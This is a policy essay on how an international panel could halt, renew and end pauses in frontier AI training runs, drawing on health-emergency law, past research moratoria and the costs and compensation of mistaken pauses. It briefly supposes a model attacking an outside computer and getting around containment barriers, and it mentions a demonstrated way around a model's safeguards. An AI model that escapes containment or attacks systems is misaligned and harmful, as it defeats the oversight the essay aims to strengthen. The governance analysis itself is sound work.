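Governments have also gone further than WHO advised. WHO recommended against travel and trade restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, but many governments restricted travel from China soon afterwards. WHO gave the same advice at the start of the 2026 Ebola emergency. Article 43 allows a state to take stricter measures than WHO recommends if it bases them on scientific evidence or, where that evidence is insufficient, on the available information. A state that refuses travellers entry, or delays them for more than 24 hours, generally has to give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and it must review the measure within three months.

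WHO can ask a state to reconsider a ban but can't overrule it. Article 43 requires a review but sets no expiry date, so a government that still wants its ban after the review can keep it.

### Food safety reviews without a fixed date

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health is even looser. Under Article 5.7, a country can restrict imports provisionally when there isn't enough scientific evidence for a full risk assessment. The country must base the restriction on the relevant information available, seek the missing evidence, and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time". The article sets no fixed deadline for the review and doesn't end the restriction if the country fails to carry it out.

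A country that thinks another's review is late has to bring a dispute. The United States did so over Japan's rule that exporters had to test quarantine treatments separately on each variety of certain fruits. In 1999 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a reasonable period for review depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to obtain. The duty to review had by then existed for about four years, and the Appellate Body found that Japan had taken too long because the information would have been relatively easy to collect.

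This flexibility is useful for plant pests, because research may take several growing seasons and a fixed date could force a country to lift a sensible restriction before the results are in. But an AI developer could lose its entire lead while governments argued over what was reasonable, so a training halt needs an expiry date. A treaty should still adopt the duty to seek evidence. If the panel has run no new tests since its last decision, it should not be able to renew a halt on the grounds that the evidence is still incomplete.

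### Renewing a halt that binds

Health emergencies are a poor guide to who should decide on renewing a training halt. Governments can let the Director-General make the final decision alone because they remain free to ignore the recommendations. The United States and China would be much less willing to give one official the power to keep their leading developers' training runs stopped. Renewal would probably need a vote that excludes both the developer's government and the state that raised the alarm, as in the voting rule suggested earlier.

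A government facing an outbreak and a halted AI developer also have different interests. The government may fear losing trade and tourism, but it wants to stop the disease, and a declaration can help it attract money and expertise. The developer gains little from an extension and controls much of the evidence. Other states can also detect an outbreak more easily, because infected travellers turn up in their hospitals, whereas a model that stays on the developer's computers may leave no trace elsewhere.

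Renewing a training halt would also impose a much greater burden. Vaccinating travellers is fairly cheap, so few governments have a strong reason to oppose another three months of it. But three months is three-eighths to three-quarters of the four-to-eight-month lead mentioned earlier, so a developer would contest every renewal. That should improve the panel's reasons but might also pressure it into ending a halt too soon.

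Applying a sunset rule to a confirmed halt creates a further danger because a developer, unlike a virus, can refuse to make repairs and wait for the halt to expire. A confirmed halt also rests on strong evidence. With the illustrative values used earlier, a run that showed two warning signs and then failed the assessors' test has about an 82% chance of being dangerous, so it would be reckless to let it resume because a committee failed to meet.

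Under one workable rule, a confirmed halt and the finding behind it would expire after 90 days. That is long enough for most repairs and a new round of tests, and the developer could ask for earlier release. Assessors would report by day 60, and the panel would publish its reasons before the vote, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. If the renewal vote failed, the halt would end. If the panel had not voted, the halt would be extended once, for two weeks, while the council of member governments decided. The panel could count a developer's refusal to repair a proven fault as a reason to renew.

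After two renewals, or about nine months, the panel would lose the power to extend the halt. If the danger remained, the governments would have to adopt a longer-term restriction through a separate procedure and with different expert advisers, as WHO did for COVID-19. They should set up that procedure when they sign the agreement. Otherwise, at nine months they would have to choose between releasing a model they still thought dangerous and ignoring their own deadline.

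## Temporary bans that lasted longer than planned

Critics of pauses often claim that temporary bans become permanent. The polio recommendations, renewed for twelve years, seem to support this claim, as do several well-known bans on research, farming and whaling. If the same happened to training halts, a pause planned for four weeks would last much longer, and a panel would need stronger evidence to impose one.

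Six of the eight cases below ran past their original dates. The other two ended fairly promptly.

| What stopped | Planned length | Actual length | Condition for ending | If nobody acted | Why it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on the spread of H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 369 days | A date, later replaced by clear safety rules | Work could resume; after the change, it stayed stopped | Some countries had no rules yet |
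| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | Under a year | 38 months | A new federal policy | It stayed stopped | The policy was late |
| US funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, 2025 | At least 120 days | Nearly 15 months, then a ban on part of it | A new federal policy | It stayed stopped | The policy was late and added conditions |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | No end date; review by 1990 | 40 years by 2026 | A three-quarters vote | It stayed stopped | Opponents lacked the votes |
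| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland, 2005 | 5 years | At least 20 years | An expiry date | Growing could begin | Parliament kept renewing the ban |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months, then a few tests until 1996 | More than 30 years | A date | A few tests could resume | Presidents chose not to test |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until a conference in early 1975 | 7 months to 2 years | Agreement on safeguards | Unclear, since it was voluntary | Official guidelines took until 1976 |
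| Boeing 787 flights, 2013 | None set | Just over 3 months | Proof that the batteries were safe | Planes stayed on the ground | Engineers had to redesign the battery |

### Waiting for new rules

By late 2011, two research teams had found ways to make H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. The natural virus rarely infected people but killed more than half of those it infected. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments to give governments time to consider the risks.

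The pause on H5N1 bird flu transmission research continued past its original deadline. *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) describes a meeting that WHO held in February, four weeks into the pause. The participants recommended continuing the pause until "the relevant authorities" had fully clarified the safety conditions for further work. They called this task urgent but set no new date.

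By the end of March, soon after the original 60 days ran out, some of the concerns had been addressed. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), an American advisory board had dropped its objection to publishing the two studies in full. Dutch advisers had told their government that existing safety conditions at one of the two laboratories were still adequate. But Canada's health agency wanted the highest level of containment for any such virus that could spread efficiently between people, and the United States had not decided. In October, Fouchier and his colleagues argued that it was unreasonable to wait for every country. They had an interest in resuming their own experiments, but the Dutch laboratory was waiting for decisions that had little to do with its own safety.

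The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013. Even then, they would resume work only in countries with clear rules, which did not yet include the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. In *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Greenfieldboyce quotes Fouchier complaining that waiting for rules might take "another one, two, three years", but the United States issued its rules four weeks later.

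A second deadline might have helped, but it would probably have helped more to let each laboratory resume work once its own country had approved its safeguards. An AI agreement should likewise make permission to resume depend on the assessment of the flagged run. If it depended on governments agreeing how to regulate a whole kind of training, a developer could finish its repairs in a month and then wait years to resume.

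The next American pause came in 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved engineered pandemic viruses, but they led the government to pause some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities. From 17 October, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

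The U.S. Government (2014) aimed to finish within a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing a policy. The advice and the policy in turn took 19 months each. The funding pause had no expiry date, and officials faced no stated consequence for missing their target.

The delay in the advice is easier to defend. A contractor did not deliver its analysis of the risks and benefits until April 2016, so if funding had resumed after a year, officials would not have had the assessment they had paused funding to obtain. Officials achieved much less in the last 11 months of the pause. The White House science office published its guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted the same definition, principles and review provisions in December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause for the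 National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, on the day the department's policy came out.

Epstein explains that the science office had no legal authority to impose a policy, so each department had to write its own. Only the health department did, so the pause stayed in force for the others, though he cautions against assuming that any of them had wanted to fund such work.

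The pause involved a small number of experiments. The NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect (U.S. Government, 2014). Two of the paused projects went through the new review in 2018, and reviewers approved both with changes.

A sunset rule would have ended the pause sooner, but perhaps too soon. A better fallback would have been for the health department to review the paused projects individually after a year, as it had done with certain H5N1 proposals since 2013, instead of continuing to block them all. Similarly, if the full assessment of a halted training run is late and the danger is not urgent, the run could continue in short steps supervised by the assessors.

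### New conditions at the exit

The United States suspended such research again in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials had completed a new policy. It gave them 120 days, and they missed the deadline. According to Reason (2025), Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, saw no practical reason for the delay.

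The administration released the policy on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). By then the suspension had lasted almost 15 months, and the policy did not end it. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous. Research that might meet the definition stays suspended until agencies have issued guidance (due within 180 days) and set up new review bodies. An independent body will then have 90 days, where practicable, to review each proposal.

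This is the clearest of the eight cases of a temporary measure becoming permanent. The ban was a deliberate decision that some research is too dangerous to fund, and people who agree with it would not call it an overrun. The continued suspension of borderline research, however, is due more to slow administration, since agencies could have prepared their guidance and review bodies while the policy was being drafted.

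The definition also expanded during the suspension. It now covers making animals or plants more susceptible to a disease and creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Adding mirror organisms was reasonable because scientists had recently warned about them. But a panel that could add new concerns to an existing halt on AI training could keep extending the halt, because assessors who spend a month studying an advanced model will probably find something else that worries them. Each new concern should require its own preliminary finding, with its own evidence and deadline.

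### Forty years without commercial whaling

The temporary ban on commercial whaling had no end date. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1986 coastal season "and thereafter". The whaling commission had to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest. The full text, quoted by the California Coastal Commission (2010), also required it to "consider modification" of the ban, but the whaling commission could meet that requirement by considering a change and rejecting it.

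The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change its catch limits, as the Council of the European Union explains, so just over a quarter of voters can keep the ban in place. In 1992 the commission set up a monitoring scheme as a framework for future quotas. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries present voted for the scheme, 11 abstained, and only Norway opposed it, because it wanted to end the ban at once. Six years later there were still no quotas, and the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) only updated the dates beside the zero limits.

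A sunset rule could have changed this result, depending on the majority needed for renewal. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. That was far too few votes to lift the ban, but if renewal had required a simple majority that year, the ban would probably have ended. By 2024 opinion had shifted. *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that 37 governments voted for a resolution supporting the ban and 12 against. That vote would have easily met a simple-majority rule for renewal and just met a three-quarters rule, which would have required 37 votes.

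Part of that shift came from opponents leaving. Japan withdrew from the commission in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially but has no vote there. Similarly, a government might withdraw from an AI agreement if its leading developer could not get a halt lifted. The remaining members would then be even less likely to lift the halt, and they would have lost their right to inspect the developer that worried them most.

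It is hard to say how much of the whaling ban's length is due to drift. Some whale populations needed decades to recover, and stopping the hunt helped them. But the commission's aims also changed. *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026), by ORCA, another campaign group, describes how the commission once mainly decided how many whales members could kill and now also works on pollution, ship strikes and entanglement in fishing gear. Many members oppose commercial whaling on principle, so better counts of whales won't persuade them to allow it. States signing an AI agreement may disagree about the purpose of a halt in the same way. If some want only to fix a fault and others want to prevent more capable models altogether, no test result will satisfy both. The states need to agree on the danger condition before any halt begins.

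### Expiry dates that changed little

In November 2005, Swiss voters banned the commercial growing of genetically modified crops for five years. The ban would have expired if parliament had done nothing, but parliament renewed it four times, extending it to the end of 2025.

Each expiry date forced a decision, and the people deciding still wanted the ban, though not because of new evidence of harm. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence that genetically modified crops damaged health or the environment. But many Swiss farmers saw a commercial advantage in selling food as free of genetic modification, and consumers remained wary. The debate later turned to newer gene-editing methods, which voters had not considered in 2005.

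In 1992 Congress halted American nuclear tests for nine months. It allowed up to 15 tests between the end of that moratorium and September 1996, and prohibited testing after that unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and kept it even after China tested a weapon that October. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and the moratorium continued although the treaty never came into force.

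Congress had planned from the start for nuclear testing to stop in 1996, although people sometimes cite the moratorium as a nine-month pause that lasted more than thirty years. The moratorium also suited the United States, which had already carried out more than a thousand tests and whose laboratories were developing computer simulations and other ways to check old weapons. A stricter sunset rule would have made little difference, because presidents were free to resume some tests and did not want to.

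So an expiry date mainly helps when a ban continues through neglect or because a minority can keep it from being lifted, and helps much less when a lasting majority gains from the ban. In an AI agreement, countries with no leading developer could form such a majority, which is a good reason for the limit on renewals suggested earlier.

### Two stops that ended

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

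Participants at the Asilomar meeting in California in February 1975 agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards matched to the risk, and that a few should remain off limits. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the moratorium to 1974–1976, presumably because the federal guidelines came out in 1976. Either way, it was much shorter than the gain-of-function funding pause. The participants didn't have to prove that the research was harmless, because they could replace the moratorium with precautions.

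The condition for ending the grounding of the Boeing 787 was even clearer. After a battery fire on one parked plane and a battery failure on another in flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded American 787s on 16 January 2013. Airlines had to show the agency that the batteries were safe before the planes could fly again. Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box to contain any fire. The agency approved the design in April, and flights resumed just over three months after the grounding.

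Investigators still had not established what caused the original failures. The agency could lift the grounding anyway because it had asked whether the new design would prevent or contain a fire, and Boeing could test that. An AI panel will often be in a similar position. Even if nobody can explain why a model attacked an outside computer, assessors may be able to show that a repaired environment prevents further attacks. This is weaker evidence than a test of a battery box, because a model may get around a barrier in ways its designers overlooked.

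The grounding ended promptly without a deadline or sunset rule, so neither is essential. A single agency had to decide, it had a test to apply, and Boeing had strong reason to finish the repair. A deadline might have hurried the agency a little, but an automatic return to flight after 60 days would have put passengers on planes with the old battery.

### How often pauses overrun

These eight cases can't show what share of temporary bans become permanent, because people write histories of the bans that lasted, while short ones, such as a three-week hold on a food shipment or OpenAI's two-week pause, soon drop out of the news. An unbiased estimate would need a list of every temporary order of a given kind, including those that ended on time.

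Reviews of American state agencies come closer to a full list of cases. Starting with Colorado in 1976, many states passed laws that close agencies on a set date unless legislators renew them. Legislators have renewed most of the agencies they reviewed. This suggests that officials usually renew an existing institution when they have to reconsider it, but it is weak evidence about short emergency orders, because closing an agency that has staff and people who rely on its services is a bigger change than letting an order expire.

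In 1988, federal officials suspended funding for transplant research using fetal tissue while a panel studied the ethics. The panel found the research acceptable, but the suspension lasted until 1993. Suspensions of biomedical research are rare, but Grady missed this one when she wrote, at the start of the H5N1 pause, that the recombinant DNA moratorium was the only other one the United States had seen.

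The three later suspensions in the table all had target dates, and they lasted between about three and six times as long as planned. Selecting famous examples doesn't fully explain this bad record. In all three, though, officials had to write rules for an entire field. A provisional halt concerns one training run, and if the agreement is well designed, assessors will already have access and a danger condition to test. A halt should therefore be easier to end than a research moratorium, unless the council that has to end it votes the way the whaling commission does.

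### The average length of a four-week pause

Even a modest risk of a long overrun makes a big difference. Suppose four out of five pauses end after four weeks as planned, and the fifth lasts a year. The average, or expected, length is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 52 = 13.6 weeks

Most of these pauses would last only as long as planned, but the average would be more than three times the planned length. A panel weighing the harm from a false alarm has to use the average, because it can't tell in advance which pause will overrun. Even an overrun risk of about 8% would double the expected length from four weeks to eight.

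The 20% overrun risk is an assumption, and the historical cases are too few and too different to replace it with a measured rate. It illustrates how much the case for pausing on weak evidence depends on lifting the pause on time. Under the earlier threshold formula, a slightly higher overrun risk of one in four roughly doubles the chance of danger needed to justify a pause.

Extensions based on new evidence should not count against the pause. If assessors reproduce the danger in week four and the halt lasts a year while the developer repairs the model, the extra 48 weeks are a response to a confirmed danger. A halt drifts when it continues although nobody has learned anything new. The gain-of-function funding pause had some of both. Officials were still waiting for a useful analysis until April 2016, but during 2017 they were waiting mostly for paperwork. A panel can distinguish the two by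 recording at each extension what the assessors have learned since the last one.

Limiting the length of overruns would shorten the average pause more than making overruns somewhat rarer. Halving the risk of a year-long overrun to 10% would bring the average down to 8.8 weeks. If one pause in five still overran but ended by day 100, the last of the staged deadlines suggested earlier, the average would be about six weeks. The 100-day limit would have to cover every extension not based on a confirmed finding, including those a council granted because its own rules were not ready.

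## What a mistaken pause costs and who should pay

A pause that ends on time can still be a mistake. If the run was safe, its developer has lost weeks to a danger that didn't exist, and customers wait longer for a better model. The earlier formulas combined several losses into one weekly cost, but a developer can recover some of them much more easily than others.

### The bill for two weeks

Suppose a panel stops a run on 100,000 chips for 14 days, and each chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The idle time costs

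100,000 × $2 × 24 × 14 = $67.2 million

The table adds rough figures for the other losses.

| Loss | Rough size for a 14-day pause | How much is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | $67 million | Most, if the chips can do other work |
| Idle staff | $12 million | Most, since staff can change projects |
| Delayed sales | Up to $920 million a quarter until the developer catches up | Some, if later stages go faster |
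| Lost lead | 15% of a three-month lead | Little, unless rivals stop too |
| Delayed benefits to users | $92 million | None |

The staff figure is based on a guess that 300 people work on the run and cost $1 million a year each. The figure for users is based on a guess that 10 million people would each get $20 a month more in value from the new model than they pay for it.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the chip figure is realistic, or somewhat low. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That is about $49 million a day, or $692 million every two weeks, for everything from research to serving customers. A two-week pause would leave about $69 million of this capacity idle if the run used a tenth of it, and $208 million if the run used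 30%.

The cost of a pause is growing quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic expected to pay one supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI had delivered all the agreed computing power, probably in December. A two-week pause in a run that used all of that capacity would cost about $1.4 billion.

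The developer usually can't stop paying for the chips during a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that Anthropic owes its largest cloud suppliers fixed sums "regardless of actual usage". But a developer can put the chips to other work, such as serving customers or running small experiments. If that work is worth three-quarters as much as the paused training, the loss falls from $67.2 million to $16.8 million. The AI Futures Project thinks that preparation could make slowing down less costly, according to a passage quoted in a comment on AI Futures. One example would be a ready plan for moving chips to other jobs.

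Staff can be reassigned too. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued during its six-week delay. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei says in a footnote that this work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. A developer halted mid-run would be in a similar position, and would also have a checkpoint preserving the training already done.

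### Sales, lead and reputation

Anthropic warns in its October share prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warns that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are little help in estimating the size of the loss. The revenue figures in the same filing are more useful. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so the company has good reason to fear delay.

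The sales estimate in the table uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. At that growth rate, a company running two weeks behind schedule has about 5.5% less revenue at any given time, or about $920 million less over such a quarter. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that all growth comes from new models and that pausing one run delays every later product. The lost profit would be smaller, about $100 million at Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11% if costs fell in proportion to sales, though many costs wouldn't fall because chip contracts are fixed.

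An estimate of the cost of a mistaken pause should not count both the rent on the idle chips and the delayed sales in full. The developer would have paid the rent anyway, and it rented the chips to make those sales.

A pause may not delay a product. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, while it was holding back the pretraining of a later model. Any loss will appear only when that later model is due, and by then many other things will have affected its release date. A tribunal asked to award lost sales would have to guess what would have happened without the pause.

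The lost lead is even harder to value in money. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are so closely matched, according to WPXI. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a two-week pause would use up 4% to 8% of it.

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests, and about three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* judged that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei said that holding Mythos back from February to June 2026 probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic took in $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so a developer can lose first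 place and still do very well.

Short pauses over false alarms have done much less harm. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, staff tested the model for almost a week, found it less capable than they had feared, and released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful because of market pressure, but the delay had no obvious lasting effect.

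Share prices are a poor guide to what a delay costs. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, but this does not show that investors thought the delay cost nothing, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay and index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic has also faced an official stop. On 12 June 2026, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign national could use them, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

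This order stopped the use of finished models, so it cut off sales at once, which a halt to training would not do. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* described how the suspension added to the pressure on Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that such measures could do "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Money does not easily repair a reputation, so a panel that clears a run should say so as publicly as it announced the halt.

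A compensation rule would also need a way to determine which losses the order caused. American customers lost access because Anthropic had no way to separate them from foreign ones. The government could argue that the company was responsible for this, and Anthropic could reply that nobody could have built a system to separate them in an evening.

### Three meanings of "wrongly imposed"

People who call a pause mistaken may mean that the training run proved safe, that the evidence was inadequate at the time, or that the authority broke its own procedure. Each meaning would make different developers eligible for payment.

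| What happened | Paid if the rule looks at safety | Paid if it looks at the evidence | Paid if it looks at procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, proper hearing, safe run | Yes | No | No |
| Weak evidence, proper hearing, dangerous run | No | Yes | No |
| Good evidence, missed hearing, dangerous run | No | No | Yes |

Paying developers whenever a paused run turns out to be safe is generous, because a panel acting on preliminary evidence expects to stop many safe runs. In the earlier example with two warning signs, the chance of danger was 34%, so about two-thirds of such pauses would lead to a payment even if the panel never made an avoidable mistake. Assessors also can't prove that a run is safe; they can only fail to confirm that it is dangerous. If their test is right 90% of the time, about 5% of the developers who were paid would have dangerous runs.

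Under a rule based on the evidence, the panel is judged by what it knew when it acted. This is fairer to the panel, but the developer of a safe run usually gets no compensation. The rule also needs an exception for developers who withheld the information that would have cleared them.

A breach of procedure needs a remedy even when it makes no difference to the outcome, but the remedy can be small. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered pupils suspended from school without a proper hearing. It held that if the suspensions were justified, the pupils could recover no more than a dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them. A treaty could likewise give the developer a formal ruling and a token sum if the panel failed to hear the developer but would have halted the run anyway.

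The June order shows how much the three meanings can differ. Anthropic disputed the evidence, saying the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*. It also disputed the procedure. San Marino RTV's *Pressioni governo Usa su Anthropic* quotes the company as accepting that government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, but saying that this order met none of those principles.

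Lifting the order did not settle the separate question of whether the models were safe. The commerce secretary wrote that his department had evaluated the risks "now presented", which leaves open whether they had been greater on 12 June. Mythos 5 became available again only to a vetted group of American organisations. Under a rule based only on safety, Anthropic and the government could have argued for years.

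### Bonds for court orders

American courts use the safe-run approach, with a limit. Someone who asks a federal court for a restraining order or preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond, which covers the other side's losses if the court later finds that they were wrongfully restrained. Several appeals courts consider a restraint wrongful if it stopped someone from doing what they had a right to do all along, so the applicant pays even if the judge decided sensibly on the evidence available at the time.

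Lewis Galoob Toys benefited from this rule. In 1990 Nintendo obtained an injunction that blocked Galoob's Game Genie, a device that let players alter Nintendo's games, for about a year. Galoob then won at trial, and in 1994 an appeals court upheld an award of the entire $15 million bond. The bond generally limits what the restrained party can recover, so recovery depends heavily on the judge's guess about losses at the start.

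English courts usually ask the applicant for an undertaking in damages, a promise to pay for the restrained party's losses if the court later decides that party deserves compensation. The undertaking generally has no fixed limit, which protects the restrained party better but makes applying riskier.

The US government, however, doesn't have to post a bond, and English courts do not normally demand an undertaking from an authority that is enforcing the law. The reasoning is that a company seeking an injunction is protecting its own interests, while an authority acts for the public and might not act at all if each case put its budget at risk. A treaty panel resembles a public authority, but a state that raises an alarm about its rival's leading developer also has something to gain, so there is a better case for asking it to put up money.

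### Temporary building bans

Owners of restricted property have a weaker claim in American law. In the early 1980s a planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a regional plan. Landowners argued that the government had temporarily taken all use of their land and automatically owed them compensation under the constitutional rule that it must pay for property it takes.

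The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The majority reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends, so a temporary ban doesn't make it worthless. It also worried that paying for every delay would make ordinary planning too expensive or push officials into hasty decisions. Owners could still seek payment under a case-by-case test, which weighs the economic loss, their reasonable expectations and the nature of the government action. The majority added that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

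A developer that lost four weeks would find it hard to win under this decision. The Court's point about land doesn't carry over to longer halts in AI training, because a half-trained model would be almost worthless after 32 months, while a plot by a lake would still be there. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, courts should begin to apply special scepticism after a few months, well before a year.

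### Culled animals and unsold cucumbers

Governments often pay farmers whose animals they kill to stop a disease, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The United States pays the market value of poultry it orders destroyed because of bird flu, but not of birds that have already died from it. England pays for birds that are healthy at the time of the cull. In both countries, farmers who report early get more because fewer of their birds have fallen ill. Neither country pays farmers for the months when their sheds stand empty.

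These schemes also show how payments can go wrong. Some American poultry farms received money after more than one outbreak, and in 2024 the agriculture department began requiring previously infected farms to pass a biosecurity audit to qualify again. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, officials offered fixed rates to speed up the slaughter but set them so high that they became the minimum for individual valuations.

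Unlike a cull, which destroys the farmer's property, a pause leaves the developer with a checkpoint. The livestock rules are therefore a better model for training that a developer has to discard than for the pause itself, and the developer of a safe run should rarely have to discard anything.

A food warning is the case closest to a false alarm. On 26 May 2011, during an *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, Hamburg's health authority announced that it had found harmful *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. Shoppers across Europe stopped buying them. Within days, further tests showed that the strain on the cucumbers differed from the one in the patients. Investigators later traced the outbreak, which killed about 50 people, to sprouts from a farm in northern Germany.

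The European Union paid vegetable growers about €227 million, of which about €71 million went to Spain. Growers of several vegetables could claim roughly half the usual price for produce they had withdrawn from sale, without showing that any official was at fault. Spanish exporters had put their losses at around €200 million a week, so the money covered only a small part of those losses.

Frunet, one of the exporters that Hamburg had named, sued the city as well. Under German law, public bodies have to pay only if officials breached their duties, so a false warning alone isn't enough. A Hamburg court found the city liable in 2015, more than four years after the warning. The EU's payments were small but fairly quick. The court could in principle award full losses, but an AI developer that waited four years for a ruling would have lost any lead long before then.

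Whether the cucumber warning was "wrongly imposed" depends on what the term means. The cucumbers did carry harmful bacteria, so the authority had some evidence for a warning, even though it named the wrong source for the outbreak.

### Arguments for and against paying

Compensation makes a developer readier to report a warning sign. Suppose reporting leads to a pause that costs *C*, and the developer expects to get back a share *k* of that cost. If it hides the sign, there is a chance *g* that inspectors find out and fine it *F*. Leaving aside its own fear of the danger, the developer does better by reporting if

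(1−*k*) × *C* < *g* × *F*

If a pause would cost a developer $67.2 million and concealment has a 20% chance of discovery, the fine must be above $336 million to deter concealment when there is no compensation. If the developer expects to recover half that cost, a fine above $168 million is enough. Compensation therefore helps most where inspectors rarely catch concealment or governments won't agree to large fines.

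This incentive may be weak for the richest developers. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so $67.2 million is about 0.05% of its reserves. It is also only 7% of the $920 million in quarterly sales that a two-week delay might cost. A company worried about losing its lead won't hand over its logs for that amount, though a smaller developer might. Many taxpayers would also object to paying companies this rich for a precaution taken on the public's behalf.

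If the authority has to pay for false alarms, its officials may check the evidence more carefully, but they may also become too timid to act. One mistaken two-week pause would use up two-thirds of the annual budget estimated earlier for CAISI, the American testing centre, at about $100 million. An agency in that position would probably wait for stronger evidence than the danger justified, so any payments should come from a separate source.

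Compensation could also reward careless developers. A company with badly built test environments will set off more alarms, and if some of these prove false, it will collect more money than a careful rival. A company whose run was going badly might even welcome a paid pause. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a developer whose carelessness caused the alarm should bear the cost of the pause.

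Compensation, however, only moves the loss from the developer to someone else, so the panel should still count the whole loss when it decides whether to act. But compensation can improve the assessment if it leads developers to give assessors better access. With the earlier illustrative values, a four-week pause is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above 3.3% when the test is right 80% of the time, and above 1.9% when it is right 90% of the time. If better access raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, the panel could justifiably act on weaker evidence. Compensation should therefore depend on the access developers give.

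### Four ways to pay

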